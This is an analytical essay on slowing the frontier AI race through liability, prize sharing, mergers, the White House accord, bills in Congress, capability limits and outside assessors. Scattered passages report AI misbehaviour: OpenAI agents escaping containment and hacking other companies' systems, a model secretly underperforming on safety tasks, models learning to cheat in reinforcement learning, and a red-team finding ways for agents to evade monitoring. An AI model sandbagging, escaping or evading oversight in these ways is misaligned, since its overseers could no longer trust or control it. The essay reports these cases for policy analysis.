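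No company could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and there might be no court left to collect it. Tan therefore proposes that developers put up money in advance, through a catastrophe bond or an escrow account, and forfeit it if they launch without an independent safety certificate. In the equations, by contrast, a developer loses the money only if its system proves unsafe. A certain loss deters more than a possible loss of the same size, so the bond could be much smaller. In the example, forfeiting 80 for any uncertified launch would deter a developer as much as a 20 percent chance of losing 400. However, the smaller bond would be enough only if the certifier can tell whether a system is safe.

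Prize sharing has to be generous to work. If the loser gets a tenth of the value, the launch value rises only from 12.5 to 15.6. The share that closes the suicide region is

S = (1 − q)D / (I + 2(1 − q)D)

which is 44 percent in the example. At 50 percent, neither rival would ever want to launch first, because the second would get the same income without paying the cost. Tan accepts the risk of too much delay because its costs are finite, although Bostrom would count the people who died waiting.

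Both remedies need an authority that can force developers to comply, and no such authority exists worldwide. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a voluntary alternative. A broker would help developers share computing power, data and discoveries, and spend its fees on alignment research. Developers would use the broker because finding and policing such deals themselves would cost more than the fee. Each deal would also bring AGI sooner, so the fee must match the danger the deal adds. Kapelko proves that the suicide region eventually closes if the fees pay for research that does not itself speed up capabilities. This condition is hard to meet because much safety research also makes AI more useful. The deals would also speed up the race before the research produced results.

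### Whether a limited disaster would stop the race

In Tan's view, a disaster short of extinction, such as an AI system shutting down hospitals, helps only if it leads governments to impose liability or prize sharing. Tan disagrees with the many people who expect such a disaster to make developers cooperate. The disaster might convince developers that *D* is larger than they thought, but *D* does not affect when they launch. Developers who think they are safer than their rivals might even speed up.

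This conclusion assumes that waiting doesn't change the odds of a catastrophe. Suppose instead that if one developer holds back, the other feels less pressure, tests for longer and launches a system that is 90 percent likely to be safe. Being first is then better only if the system is worth more than 37.5 when *D* is 200, or more than 50 when *D* is 300, so a worse disaster does give a developer more reason to hold back.

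Tan's comparison also omits the case where both rivals wait. If the system is worth 50 in the example, each rival gets 0 when both wait, which is better than −10 or −40. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can sustain this restraint if they can see each other's progress, and a higher hazard makes it easier. Tan cites a similar result from a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, but replies that it applies before a race begins, and that once the race is under way, each side assumes the other will speed up. Tan's conclusion is therefore strongest for rivals who no longer expect each other to hold back.

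A disaster could also change developers' estimate of *q*. If the estimate fell from 80 to 40 percent, the launch value in the example would double from 12.5 to 25, still far too low for safety.

The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 gives some support to each side. It helped persuade Amodei to call for a slower pace, which shows that a limited incident can change what a leading developer wants. But he mainly asked for coordination and government help, which fits Tan's view that warnings work mainly by leading to new rules.

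### Ways to share the prize

Strategists have suggested several arrangements that would give the losers a share or persuade a developer to leave the race.

| Arrangement | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Is it in force? | Could anyone enforce it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Windfall clause | Companies that sign it | Profits that only a transformative AI breakthrough could bring | No, it is a proposal | Courts, if the pledge is a binding contract |
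| Cross-held equity | Developers that exchange shares | Nothing, since each gains whenever the other does | Only in part, through one-way investments | Courts, under company law |
| Shared access | The winner | An agreed level of capability | Only in part, through private licences | Courts, unless the winner can ignore them |
| Stop-and-assist promise | OpenAI | A safety-minded rival comes close to AGI | Formally, but OpenAI's newer principles leave it out | State attorneys general, weakly |

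*The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes that AI companies commit in advance to donate a significant part of any extreme profits. The money would benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to harm from the AI that earned it. The proposal doesn't promise rivals anything, though Tan treats it as a treaty that pays the runner-up. As the opening example shows, a donation alone may not make a developer more careful.

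A donation can still slow a race if developers also have valuable businesses to lose. In Gan's model, every developer keeps its business if there is no catastrophe, and the winner also gets a prize worth half of the industry's total value. Taking away two thirds of that prize would reduce it to a quarter of the remaining value and lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. A clause that took only a few percent would reduce the risk much less.

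OpenAI once had a similar arrangement, which capped investors' profits and gave its nonprofit a right to everything above the cap. OpenAI removed the caps when it restructured in October 2025, before they had redirected any large sum. The nonprofit instead received 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group critical of the change, warns that this right could lead the nonprofit to favour speed over caution. Sharing wealth with the public through the body that oversees safety can thus give that body more to gain if the company wins.

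Cross-held equity would give each developer shares in its rivals. In the opening example, each would have to own more than a quarter of the other. Google has invested in Anthropic, which gives Google a reason to welcome Anthropic's success but gives Anthropic no stake in Google's. Shares are easier to enforce than a pledge to donate, but they only divide money, so they would not reassure a government that feared a rival's military power. Cross-holdings would also give companies less reason to compete on price, so competition authorities might object.

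Shared access would let the losers use the winner's system, which could reduce both their financial loss and their fear of being dominated. Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's technology, but for years a clause would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) reports that this clause appeared to end on April 27, 2026. The licence does not ease OpenAI's race with Anthropic or Google, because it covers neither company. A winner that provided access over the internet could also cut it off. Handing over the model's parameters would prevent that, but more copies would mean more chances of theft and misuse.

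### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. According to the text in ETO AGORA, a collection of AI policy documents, OpenAI would work out the details case by case, and a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

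Such a promise reduces risk only if the developer helps a rival that is safer than itself. If B, one of the hypothetical developers from earlier sections, stepped aside and its chance of winning passed to A, the overall risk would fall from 16.5 to 12 percent. If B mistakenly helped C instead, the risk would rise to 22.5 percent. OpenAI would have to judge for itself which rival was safety-conscious and how close that rival was to building advanced AI.

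Microsoft's negotiations to invest in OpenAI in 2019 soon put pressure on the promise. Tech Brew reports that keeping it was the top safety demand of Amodei, who worked at OpenAI at the time. As the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled, in a New Yorker account that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. According to that account, Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei then read it aloud.

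The promise regained some force in 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware made OpenAI's new company adopt the Charter as its principles before they would allow the restructuring. But Not For Private Gain points out that the promise would bind the company legally only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't. The principles OpenAI published in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. In June, OpenAI said five newer principles guided its work.

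The attorneys general can still take OpenAI to court if it breaks its agreement with them. The nonprofit can dismiss the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. But *OpenAI Report Card* found in October 2026 that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sat on the company's board. Those nine would have to decide that a company they help run should give up the race. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the legal structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three ultimately settle conflicts in favour of their financial interests. If so, OpenAI is unlikely to keep this promise unless someone forces it to.

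### How the number of competitors changes the risk

A merger would have a similar effect to a kept promise, since it would remove one competitor from the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* calculates how the danger changes with the number of developers and with how much arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning the prize.

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
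| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two developers | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, contest half as decisive | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three developers, contest twice as decisive | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Each extra competitor makes developers less willing to delay, because each has one more rival to take the prize from and counts a smaller part of the total danger in its own decision. In the model, a developer with one competitor accepts a month of delay only if it cuts the hazard by at least 5 percent. The threshold rises to 8.3 percent with three developers and 10.6 percent with four. A fifth developer makes no difference because the other four already spend as much on capability research as the model allows.

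A merger that left two developers instead of three would therefore lower the risk by 22 percentage points, while one that left four instead of five would not lower it. Making the contest half as decisive lowers the risk slightly more than removing the third developer does. A one-year lead then multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by about 1.6, compared with about 2.5 in the baseline. Rules that made it easier for customers to switch to a later model could make the contest less decisive without a merger.

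Gan assumes that the total danger at a given speed does not depend on the number of developers. If each developer adds its own danger instead, the risk still rises with their number in the cases Gan calculated. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a more divided industry is more dangerous. But in Gan's model, developers do not pool their chips when their number falls. Two developers that merged and had twice the chips could progress about 1.4 times as fast while devoting the same share to research.

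A lone developer would have no rival to beat and would bear all the danger that falls on the industry. Under Gan's formula, it would choose the same speed as under a common rule, which gives a 6 percent risk. If a foreign rival of equal strength remained, there would still be two racers, and the risk would be 53 percent.

### The case for a single project

Some strategists want Western countries to merge their AGI development into one project. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) examines the idea in more detail. A single project would end the race between Western companies and could combine their chips and staff. It would also give spies fewer places to attack. A RAND report found that without government help, it may be impossible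 to stop well-resourced states from stealing a model's parameters.

A single project could also slow down when it mattered most. If pooling resources sped up American development, the United States might gain a larger lead over China. It could then use that lead to take time for safety work later, with no American rival close enough to interfere.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how a centralized AGI project could work under the US government, without taking a position on whether to create one. Congress would set up a board of technical experts with the legal power to approve or refuse each new model and each expansion of what an AI system may do. Before each stage, staff would have to present a safety case. They would also report on their models at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up training by a set amount, and whenever a model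 showed a listed dangerous ability. Senior leaders and technical staff could each order an emergency pause.

The design separates the people who manage risks from those who measure them. It also includes an audit team, protection for whistleblowers and a representative through whom staff can challenge decisions anonymously. Urgent warnings would go through a channel modelled on an American intelligence system that, in its first year, cut the time for critical reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour. Other staff would prepare for diplomacy and develop ways to check compliance with an international agreement. The project would have to remain willing to give up rapid development of AGI if it could not be done safely.

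Several countries could also share control. *AGI and World Government*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers whether the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. It argues that this possibility strengthens the case for a project run by a coalition of democracies. Each member would have a fixed share of the votes, and the arrangement would expire so that countries could negotiate a permanent one. Countries outside the coalition would receive major benefits and credible assurances that it would respect their sovereignty.

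Another Forethought discussion uses Intelsat, the international consortium that ran communications satellites, as a model. Following it would mean treating AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon. Forethought has also proposed that an international project limit only the most dangerous abilities, especially the ability to do AI research, and leave companies free to develop helpful ones. This would preserve more competition and might win companies' support, but the proposal leaves open whether developers can separate the abilities this way.

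### What one project would put at risk

The main objection is that a merger gives one organisation enormous power. A president, a general or the organisation's own managers could use its AI systems to spy on opponents, replace disloyal officials or overpower the rest of the country. Seizing power would be easier because no other organisation would have systems good enough to resist. Hadshar and Davidson find it very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad overall, but tentatively conclude that it would be bad because of this risk.

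Hastings-Woodhouse's board and audits are meant to prevent such abuse, but they work only if the government obeys them. OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Altman in 2023 and still had to take him back. The US government would have even more power over a project it owned and funded. Anthropic could at least refuse in the dispute over military uses of Claude, but the managers of a government project might not be able to.

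Control shared by many countries protects better against a single leader, because the other members could object. This works only if they can also stop the project, for example by controlling some of its chips or holding part of a key the project needs to operate. If all the computers were in the United States, an American president could ignore the other members' votes. Shared control also slows decisions, which is useful before a risky launch but dangerous in an emergency.

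A narrower monopoly would also reduce the danger. One project would carry out all the largest training runs, but it could not sell products or use its models for anything else. Competing companies would adapt its models for customers. This would end the race to train the largest models without giving one company the whole AI market, but whoever controlled the project would still have the best systems first.

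The outcome would also depend on one organisation's competence. If its safety team chose a flawed method, there would be no independent developer to find the flaw. A thief could steal everything in one break-in. A government could protect several companies to the same standard as a single merged project, so better security does not require a merger. Bureaucracy might slow a single project down, which could help safety but would also reduce the lead that the project was supposed to create.

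Foreign rivals might respond to a merger of American AI companies by speeding up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a merger would lengthen the American lead from seven months to 12, giving the merged project five more months for safety work. If China saw the merger as an attempt to dominate it and started a crash programme, the lead might instead shrink to three months, less than the separate companies had. Hadshar and Davidson think the size of the lead is the main influence on how hard the United States would race, so China's response could determine whether a merger slows the race or speeds it up.

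### The obstacle in competition law

Private companies cannot simply agree to form a single project, because competition law exists partly to stop rivals from merging into a monopoly or dividing a market. Even cooperation on safety raises suspicion. In September 2026 OpenAI revealed that it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that the companies' concern about antitrust law made many people suspect other motives.

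American law leaves some room for cooperation. Under guidance that Gan cites, the Department of Justice weighs the benefits of qualifying research ventures and technical standards against the harm to competition. An agreement on testing, or perhaps on the speed of research, would be easier to defend than one on prices or output. A full merger of the leading developers would be much harder to defend, and would probably need a new law or a government takeover. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the government might use the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private production for national defence, but notes that lawyers dispute whether it could do this without Congress or the courts.

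This obstacle also protects the public. If companies could merge whenever they claimed it would improve safety, the largest could remove its competitors and then decide for itself how careful to be. A law that created a single project could at least set conditions first, such as an independent board and an end date for its monopoly.

### When one developer is safer than several

After a merger, safety depends on whoever controls the project instead of on competition. For example, suppose that merging the invented developers A, B and C would create a project with an 8 percent risk of causing a catastrophe by accident, but would also add a separate risk that someone uses the project to seize power.

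| Situation before the merger | Risk before the merger | Added risk of a seizure of power at which the merger stops helping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The first developer decides the outcome | 16.5% | 9% |
| Any developer can endanger everyone | 54.4% | 50% |
| Any developer can endanger everyone, but each has only a 4% risk | 11.5% | 4% |

Competition is the larger danger when rivals are close together, the winner takes nearly everything, and any one developer's mistake could harm the whole world. It is also more dangerous when AI is hard to control but could be controlled with more time, because a single project could take that time. In these cases, a merger has to include the most careless developers. If C stayed outside, its 40 percent risk would remain, and C might rush to catch up with a much stronger rival.

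Dependence on a single actor is the larger danger when developers can already control their systems fairly well, because merging developers into one project would then prevent few accidents, and the main question is who gives the orders. The danger is greater if nobody outside the project could stop it, or if the merger starts a new race with a foreign government. If nobody yet knows how to control such systems and the project builds them anyway, merging the developers doesn't solve the problem, because the project could lose control just as a company could.

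## National rules that bind every developer

A common rule lets developers keep competing but limits how they do it. It sets a minimum level of care that even the most careless winner has to meet, and it removes the disadvantage of being careful alone. The table shows what each developer can expect to earn in the earlier example, where they compete for a prize of 100 and the loser gets nothing.

| This developer | If its rival is careful | If its rival cuts corners |
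| --- | --- | --- |
| Is careful | 45 | 36 |
| Cuts corners | 48 | 40 |

Each developer earns more by cutting corners, whatever its rival does, so both cut corners and each earns 40. If a rule makes both of them careful, each earns 45 and the risk of catastrophe falls from 20 to 10 percent. Both developers gain from a rule that restricts them, which is one reason a company might ask for regulation but still race if there is none.

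Someone has to enforce the rule, because a developer that secretly breaks it while its rival obeys gains 3% of the prize's value. If inspectors catch every breach, a penalty slightly above 3% is enough to deter one. If they catch one breach in five, the penalty has to exceed 15%, which is $150 billion for a prize worth $1 trillion.

### Rules on practice, release and speed

Rules on safety practice might require developers to test for dangerous abilities, guard against theft or do a minimum amount of safety research. Such rules stop developers from saving time by skipping the required work, but developers still gain as much as before from speeding up everything else.

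Rules on release keep an AI system off the market until it passes a test. In Choi and colleagues' model, such a rule would make both firms test their products before selling them, and the firms would earn more in total. But the rule would not stop them from racing to finish their products. If testing takes three months for everyone, a developer that finishes two months before its rival still reaches the market two months earlier.

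A release rule also doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into other companies' systems. A developer could also use an unreleased model for months to speed up its own AI research.

Rules on speed or capability limit how quickly AI may improve, or how capable it may become before developers meet certain conditions. They reduce the reward for hurrying, but they make secret cheating more tempting because rivals that obey the rules are holding back. In Gan's model, a developer that is level with two rivals would raise its chance of winning the prize from 33 to 44 percent by secretly getting six months ahead. Speed limits therefore need closer inspection than release rules, because inspectors have to see work that the company has not yet turned into a product.

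### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of promises about safety practice. President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the accord is not only about systems that surpass people. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of controls and audits:

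- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

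The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. In December the White House's SI Force set a deadline for the third layer, giving frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that several of these practices already existed at the companies. Before the July incident, OpenAI had a mechanism to keep its model off the internet, but the model got around it. The second and third layers could help because they require someone to check whether a control works. But the companies do not have to publish what the auditors find.

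The accord also sets no limit on speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because each developer would gain as much as before by arriving earlier. The audits could still reduce the danger if they led developers to do more safety work. To see by how much, Gan calculates the effect of requiring all three developers in the model to spend a larger share of their computing power on safety.

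| Share spent on safety | Risk if speed stays the same | Share spent on capability research after developers react | Risk after developers react | Risk with coordinated speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% (baseline) | 75% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 65% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 46% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

The second column follows from Gan's formulas. Five times as much computing power for safety would cut the risk from 75 to 53.6 percent, because the developers would also go faster. If they didn't, the risk would fall to 46 percent. If a common rule also set the speed that maximises the developers' joint profits, the risk would be 4.1 percent.

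The last row exaggerates this reaction because the model ignores income from customers. The developers in that row spend 25 percent of their computing power on safety and 75 percent on capability research, whereas a real company would need to keep some for paying users. Gan also doesn't measure how well audits work. An auditor who found a serious flaw could reduce the danger without any increase in safety spending. The central point doesn't depend on these details, since nothing in the accord makes it less rewarding to be first.

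Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei, who signed the accord for Anthropic, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If the main danger is that companies lack good internal controls, the accord addresses it, provided the companies keep their promises. But it does almost nothing to relieve competitive pressure, which Amodei had asked governments to help reduce earlier that month.

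Two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, told Senate leaders that voluntary transparency would fall short without binding federal standards. They wanted the government rather than the companies to set those standards, and they wanted mandatory independent audits.

### Existing laws and three proposals in Congress

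The European Union's AI Act already requires every company that offers a highly capable general-purpose model in the EU to assess and reduce the model's most serious risks. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requirements of this kind. These rules apply equally to every company they cover, but the state laws let each company write its own framework, so two developers can both comply while accepting very different levels of risk.

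Three proposals in Congress would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December 2026. The table draws on the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
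| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or external use |
| Who evaluates | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
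| Who can block a model | The government | The government, by refusing approval | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Power to limit the speed of progress | No direct power | No direct power | Yes |
| Status | Revised version of a bill from July | Announced on December 3 | Discussion draft |

The SAFE AI Act would come closest to the common rule in Gan's model. It would let the Commerce Department's existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what they put into development. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The bill is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy.

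Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. In Gan's baseline, the whole takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed, so if the law passed on the day takeoff began, most of its measures would take effect only as takeoff ended.

A power to stop a model would probably deter developers more than fines would. The July version of the FRONTIER Act capped fines at $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A company fined the maximum for one violation every day for a year would owe $365 million, about 0.03 percent of the $1.4 trillion valuation at which OpenAI was reportedly raising money in September. A developer suspended for three months could lose its whole lead.

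The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their AI systems take against third parties. As in Tan's model, this would make a dangerous launch less attractive, but damages beyond what the company can pay would not deter it further.

The power to block a model does little good if nobody can examine the model in time. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) makes this point about a similar proposal, under which CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. If CAISI could examine only half of them, a developer might reasonably bet that its model would go unexamined, or the whole industry might face delays unrelated to risk.

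A national rule can also lower the minimum standard if it replaces stricter state laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state requirements on auditing, risk transparency and incident reporting, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, to be the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode state laws so broadly. All three of the December proposals leave stronger state laws in place. Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in the press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

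### Limits on capability

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but developers could pass each one only after showing they had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

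Such a limit would resemble the rising safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Real developers don't know where that threshold is, but an agreement would give them the same limit to follow, even if it were set slightly too high or too low. An agreement between companies would bind only those that signed it, but a power like the one in the SAFE AI Act could apply the limit to every developer subject to American law.

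If each developer can pass a limit as soon as its own safeguards are good enough, safety work becomes a way to get ahead, but every developer will press the assessors to approve it first. If the limit instead rises for everyone at once, nobody gains a lead from safety research, so each company may leave the work to the others. A regulator could reduce that problem by requiring all of them to contribute.

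A limit also needs a measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The model reads a text and, before each word, gives a probability to every word that might come next. If it gave the *n* words that actually followed the probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ*, then

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Suppose a model gives the three words of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. A capability limit would therefore forbid developers from going below a certain perplexity until they had safeguards for a model that capable.

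Perplexity has some practical advantages. Evaluators can calculate it quickly from any text the model hasn't seen, and it keeps falling as models improve, whereas a benchmark stops being useful once models get every answer right. Developers can often predict a large model's perplexity from smaller training runs, so they could tell in advance whether a planned run would break the limit.

But the result depends on how the model divides up the text. Models usually work with pieces of words. If another model gives the same three-word text the same total probability of 1/64 but splits it into six pieces, its perplexity is the sixth root of 64, or 2. This score is much better, even though the model predicted the text no better. Evaluators can solve this by calculating perplexity per character instead.

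Jared Kaplan's objections are harder to address. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, Kaplan gave Anthropic's figures for perplexity and offered to collaborate on measurement, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that relying on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning, better tools and more time to reason can each make a model much better at tasks such as fixing a program without making it better at predicting text. A developer that had reached the perplexity limit could keep improving its model in these ways. It could also train the model to predict the official test text badly while leaving its other abilities intact. A shift towards reinforcement learning might increase the danger, because models often learn to cheat in that stage of training.

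These objections are reasons not to use perplexity as the only measure, and Kaplan did not reject the idea of limits. Each company would benefit from a measure that restricts its rivals more than itself, which is a good reason to let a regulator choose it.

### What a usable measure must do

A usable measure of an AI system's danger has to rise when the danger rises. Skill at hacking, or at doing AI research without people, tracks that danger more closely than skill at predicting text. The office of Rep. Whitesides announced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill that would help NIST, the US standards agency, track how far AI systems are building their successors. Without such information, CAISI could hardly tell whether a company was keeping to a limit on automated research.

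The measure also has to cover the whole system at its most capable, including its tools and the number of copies that work together. Inspectors must be able to repeat it on unreleased models and get results early enough to stop a training run before the model becomes dangerous. A low score must be hard for the developer or the model to fake. One OpenAI model secretly underperformed on some safety research tasks in 2026, and a model could do the same in a capability test.

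No single measure does all of this, so a regulator might use several and stop a developer when any of them exceeds its limit. Suppose each of three measures misses a dangerous model 30 percent of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss a dangerous model only 2.7 percent of the time, but at least one wrongly flags a safe model 27 percent of the time. The 2.7 percent figure is too low for a model that deliberately hides its abilities, since the model might evade all three measures at once.

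A limit on inputs, such as the computing power used in training, is easier to check because chips and electricity are hard to hide. But the limit has to get stricter as algorithms improve. If better algorithms tripled training efficiency every year, then two years from now a given amount of computing power would achieve what takes nine times as much today.

### Assessors inside the companies

Audits of finished products come too late to enforce a limit on development. Schiff, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026), called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas and wanted the law to require every company to have them.

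Two companies have voluntarily started working with outside assessors. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access much like that of its own staff. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Assessors like these can see unreleased models and compare what a company promises with what its engineers do.

An earlier exercise shows how useful this can be. Two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. It also found that OpenAI was not monitoring any reinforcement learning runs when the test began, a gap that testing a finished product could not have revealed. OpenAI now monitors all such runs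 for its most capable models.

The access has limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators see less and have less freedom to publish. At OpenAI, each organisation works within an agreed scope, and the company can remove confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. A short delay may not matter much for a study of a model's behaviour, but rivals would need to know quickly if the company had broken a speed limit.

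Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work full time inside large banks. But bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices, while METR can only report what it finds. Neither company's arrangement binds its competitors. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would do the assessments, and the Secretary of Commerce could act on what they found.

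Private assessors may be easier to recruit and can specialise, but if developers choose and pay them, a strict assessor may lose clients. The July version of the FRONTIER Act therefore required a yearly report to Congress on whether the assessors were still independent of the AI industry. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

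### Who gains from regulation

The most common objection is that regulation protects companies that are already large. If complying with a rule costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 20 percent for one that earns $100 million. Large companies can also influence how officials write the rule. Economists use the term regulatory capture for cases where a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The accord carries some risk of capture because its six signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Congress might later adopt the standards that suit those companies best.

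Lawmakers can reduce the burden by exempting small companies. The July FRONTIER Act reserved continuous outside assessment for the very largest developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the earlier federal draft covered only developers with revenue above $50 million. California and New York use a revenue test only to decide which developers count as large. Such exemptions protect competition, but if any developer can endanger everyone, a small laboratory with a dangerous model needs the same checks as a large one. It would be safer to base exemptions on how capable a developer's models are than on its revenue.

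Officials with the power to block a model could use it to punish a company that had refused government work, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests that this danger is real. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that the government be allowed to block models only over risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate those dangers. The government would have to consider an outside assessment first, and there would be safeguards against political favouritism. These protections would also make it harder for a company with friends in government to get a dangerous model approved.

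### Slow or mistaken regulators

Regulators often know less than the companies they regulate, and early rules may impose useless work while missing the real danger. Amodei says this is why Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws. By June 2026, he thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules, like those for aircraft, that would let an agency keep a model off the market if it failed a safety test.

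Even a good test will misclassify some models. Suppose five of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a test catches 80 percent of dangerous models but also fails 10 percent of safe ones. It will block four dangerous models and about nine or ten safe ones, so roughly 70 percent of the models it blocks will be safe. Companies will complain about the blocked safe models, and officials may lower the standard even though the test is working as expected. A regulator could reduce the harm from such mistakes by letting a developer release a blocked model to a small group of users first, as Anthropic did with Mythos, while assessors examine it further.

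A law that required every developer to use the same safety method would also spread any flaws in that method to all their systems. Setting the required level of safety and letting each developer choose its methods would reduce this risk. Each developer would then have to present a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that its system is safe enough for a stated use. Assessors would need more skill to judge different safety cases than to check whether everyone had followed the same procedure.

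Congress is also slow. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the first version of the FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks, which is fast for Congress. But more than four months after the bill went to committee on July 23, there was still no law. Emergency powers that take effect immediately would partly solve this, because a government could use them while it was still recruiting inspectors and writing detailed standards.

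### Moving abroad and changing methods

Developers might avoid a national rule by moving to a country without one, but moving large data centres and thousands of specialists is expensive and slow. A government can also apply its rule to every company that sells AI in its market, as the European Union does, so a developer that left would still have to comply or lose those customers. Such a rule works less well against a state project or an open-weight model, since neither needs a sales office. It also cannot stop a developer from training and using a dangerous model entirely abroad. Preventing that would take an agreement between countries.

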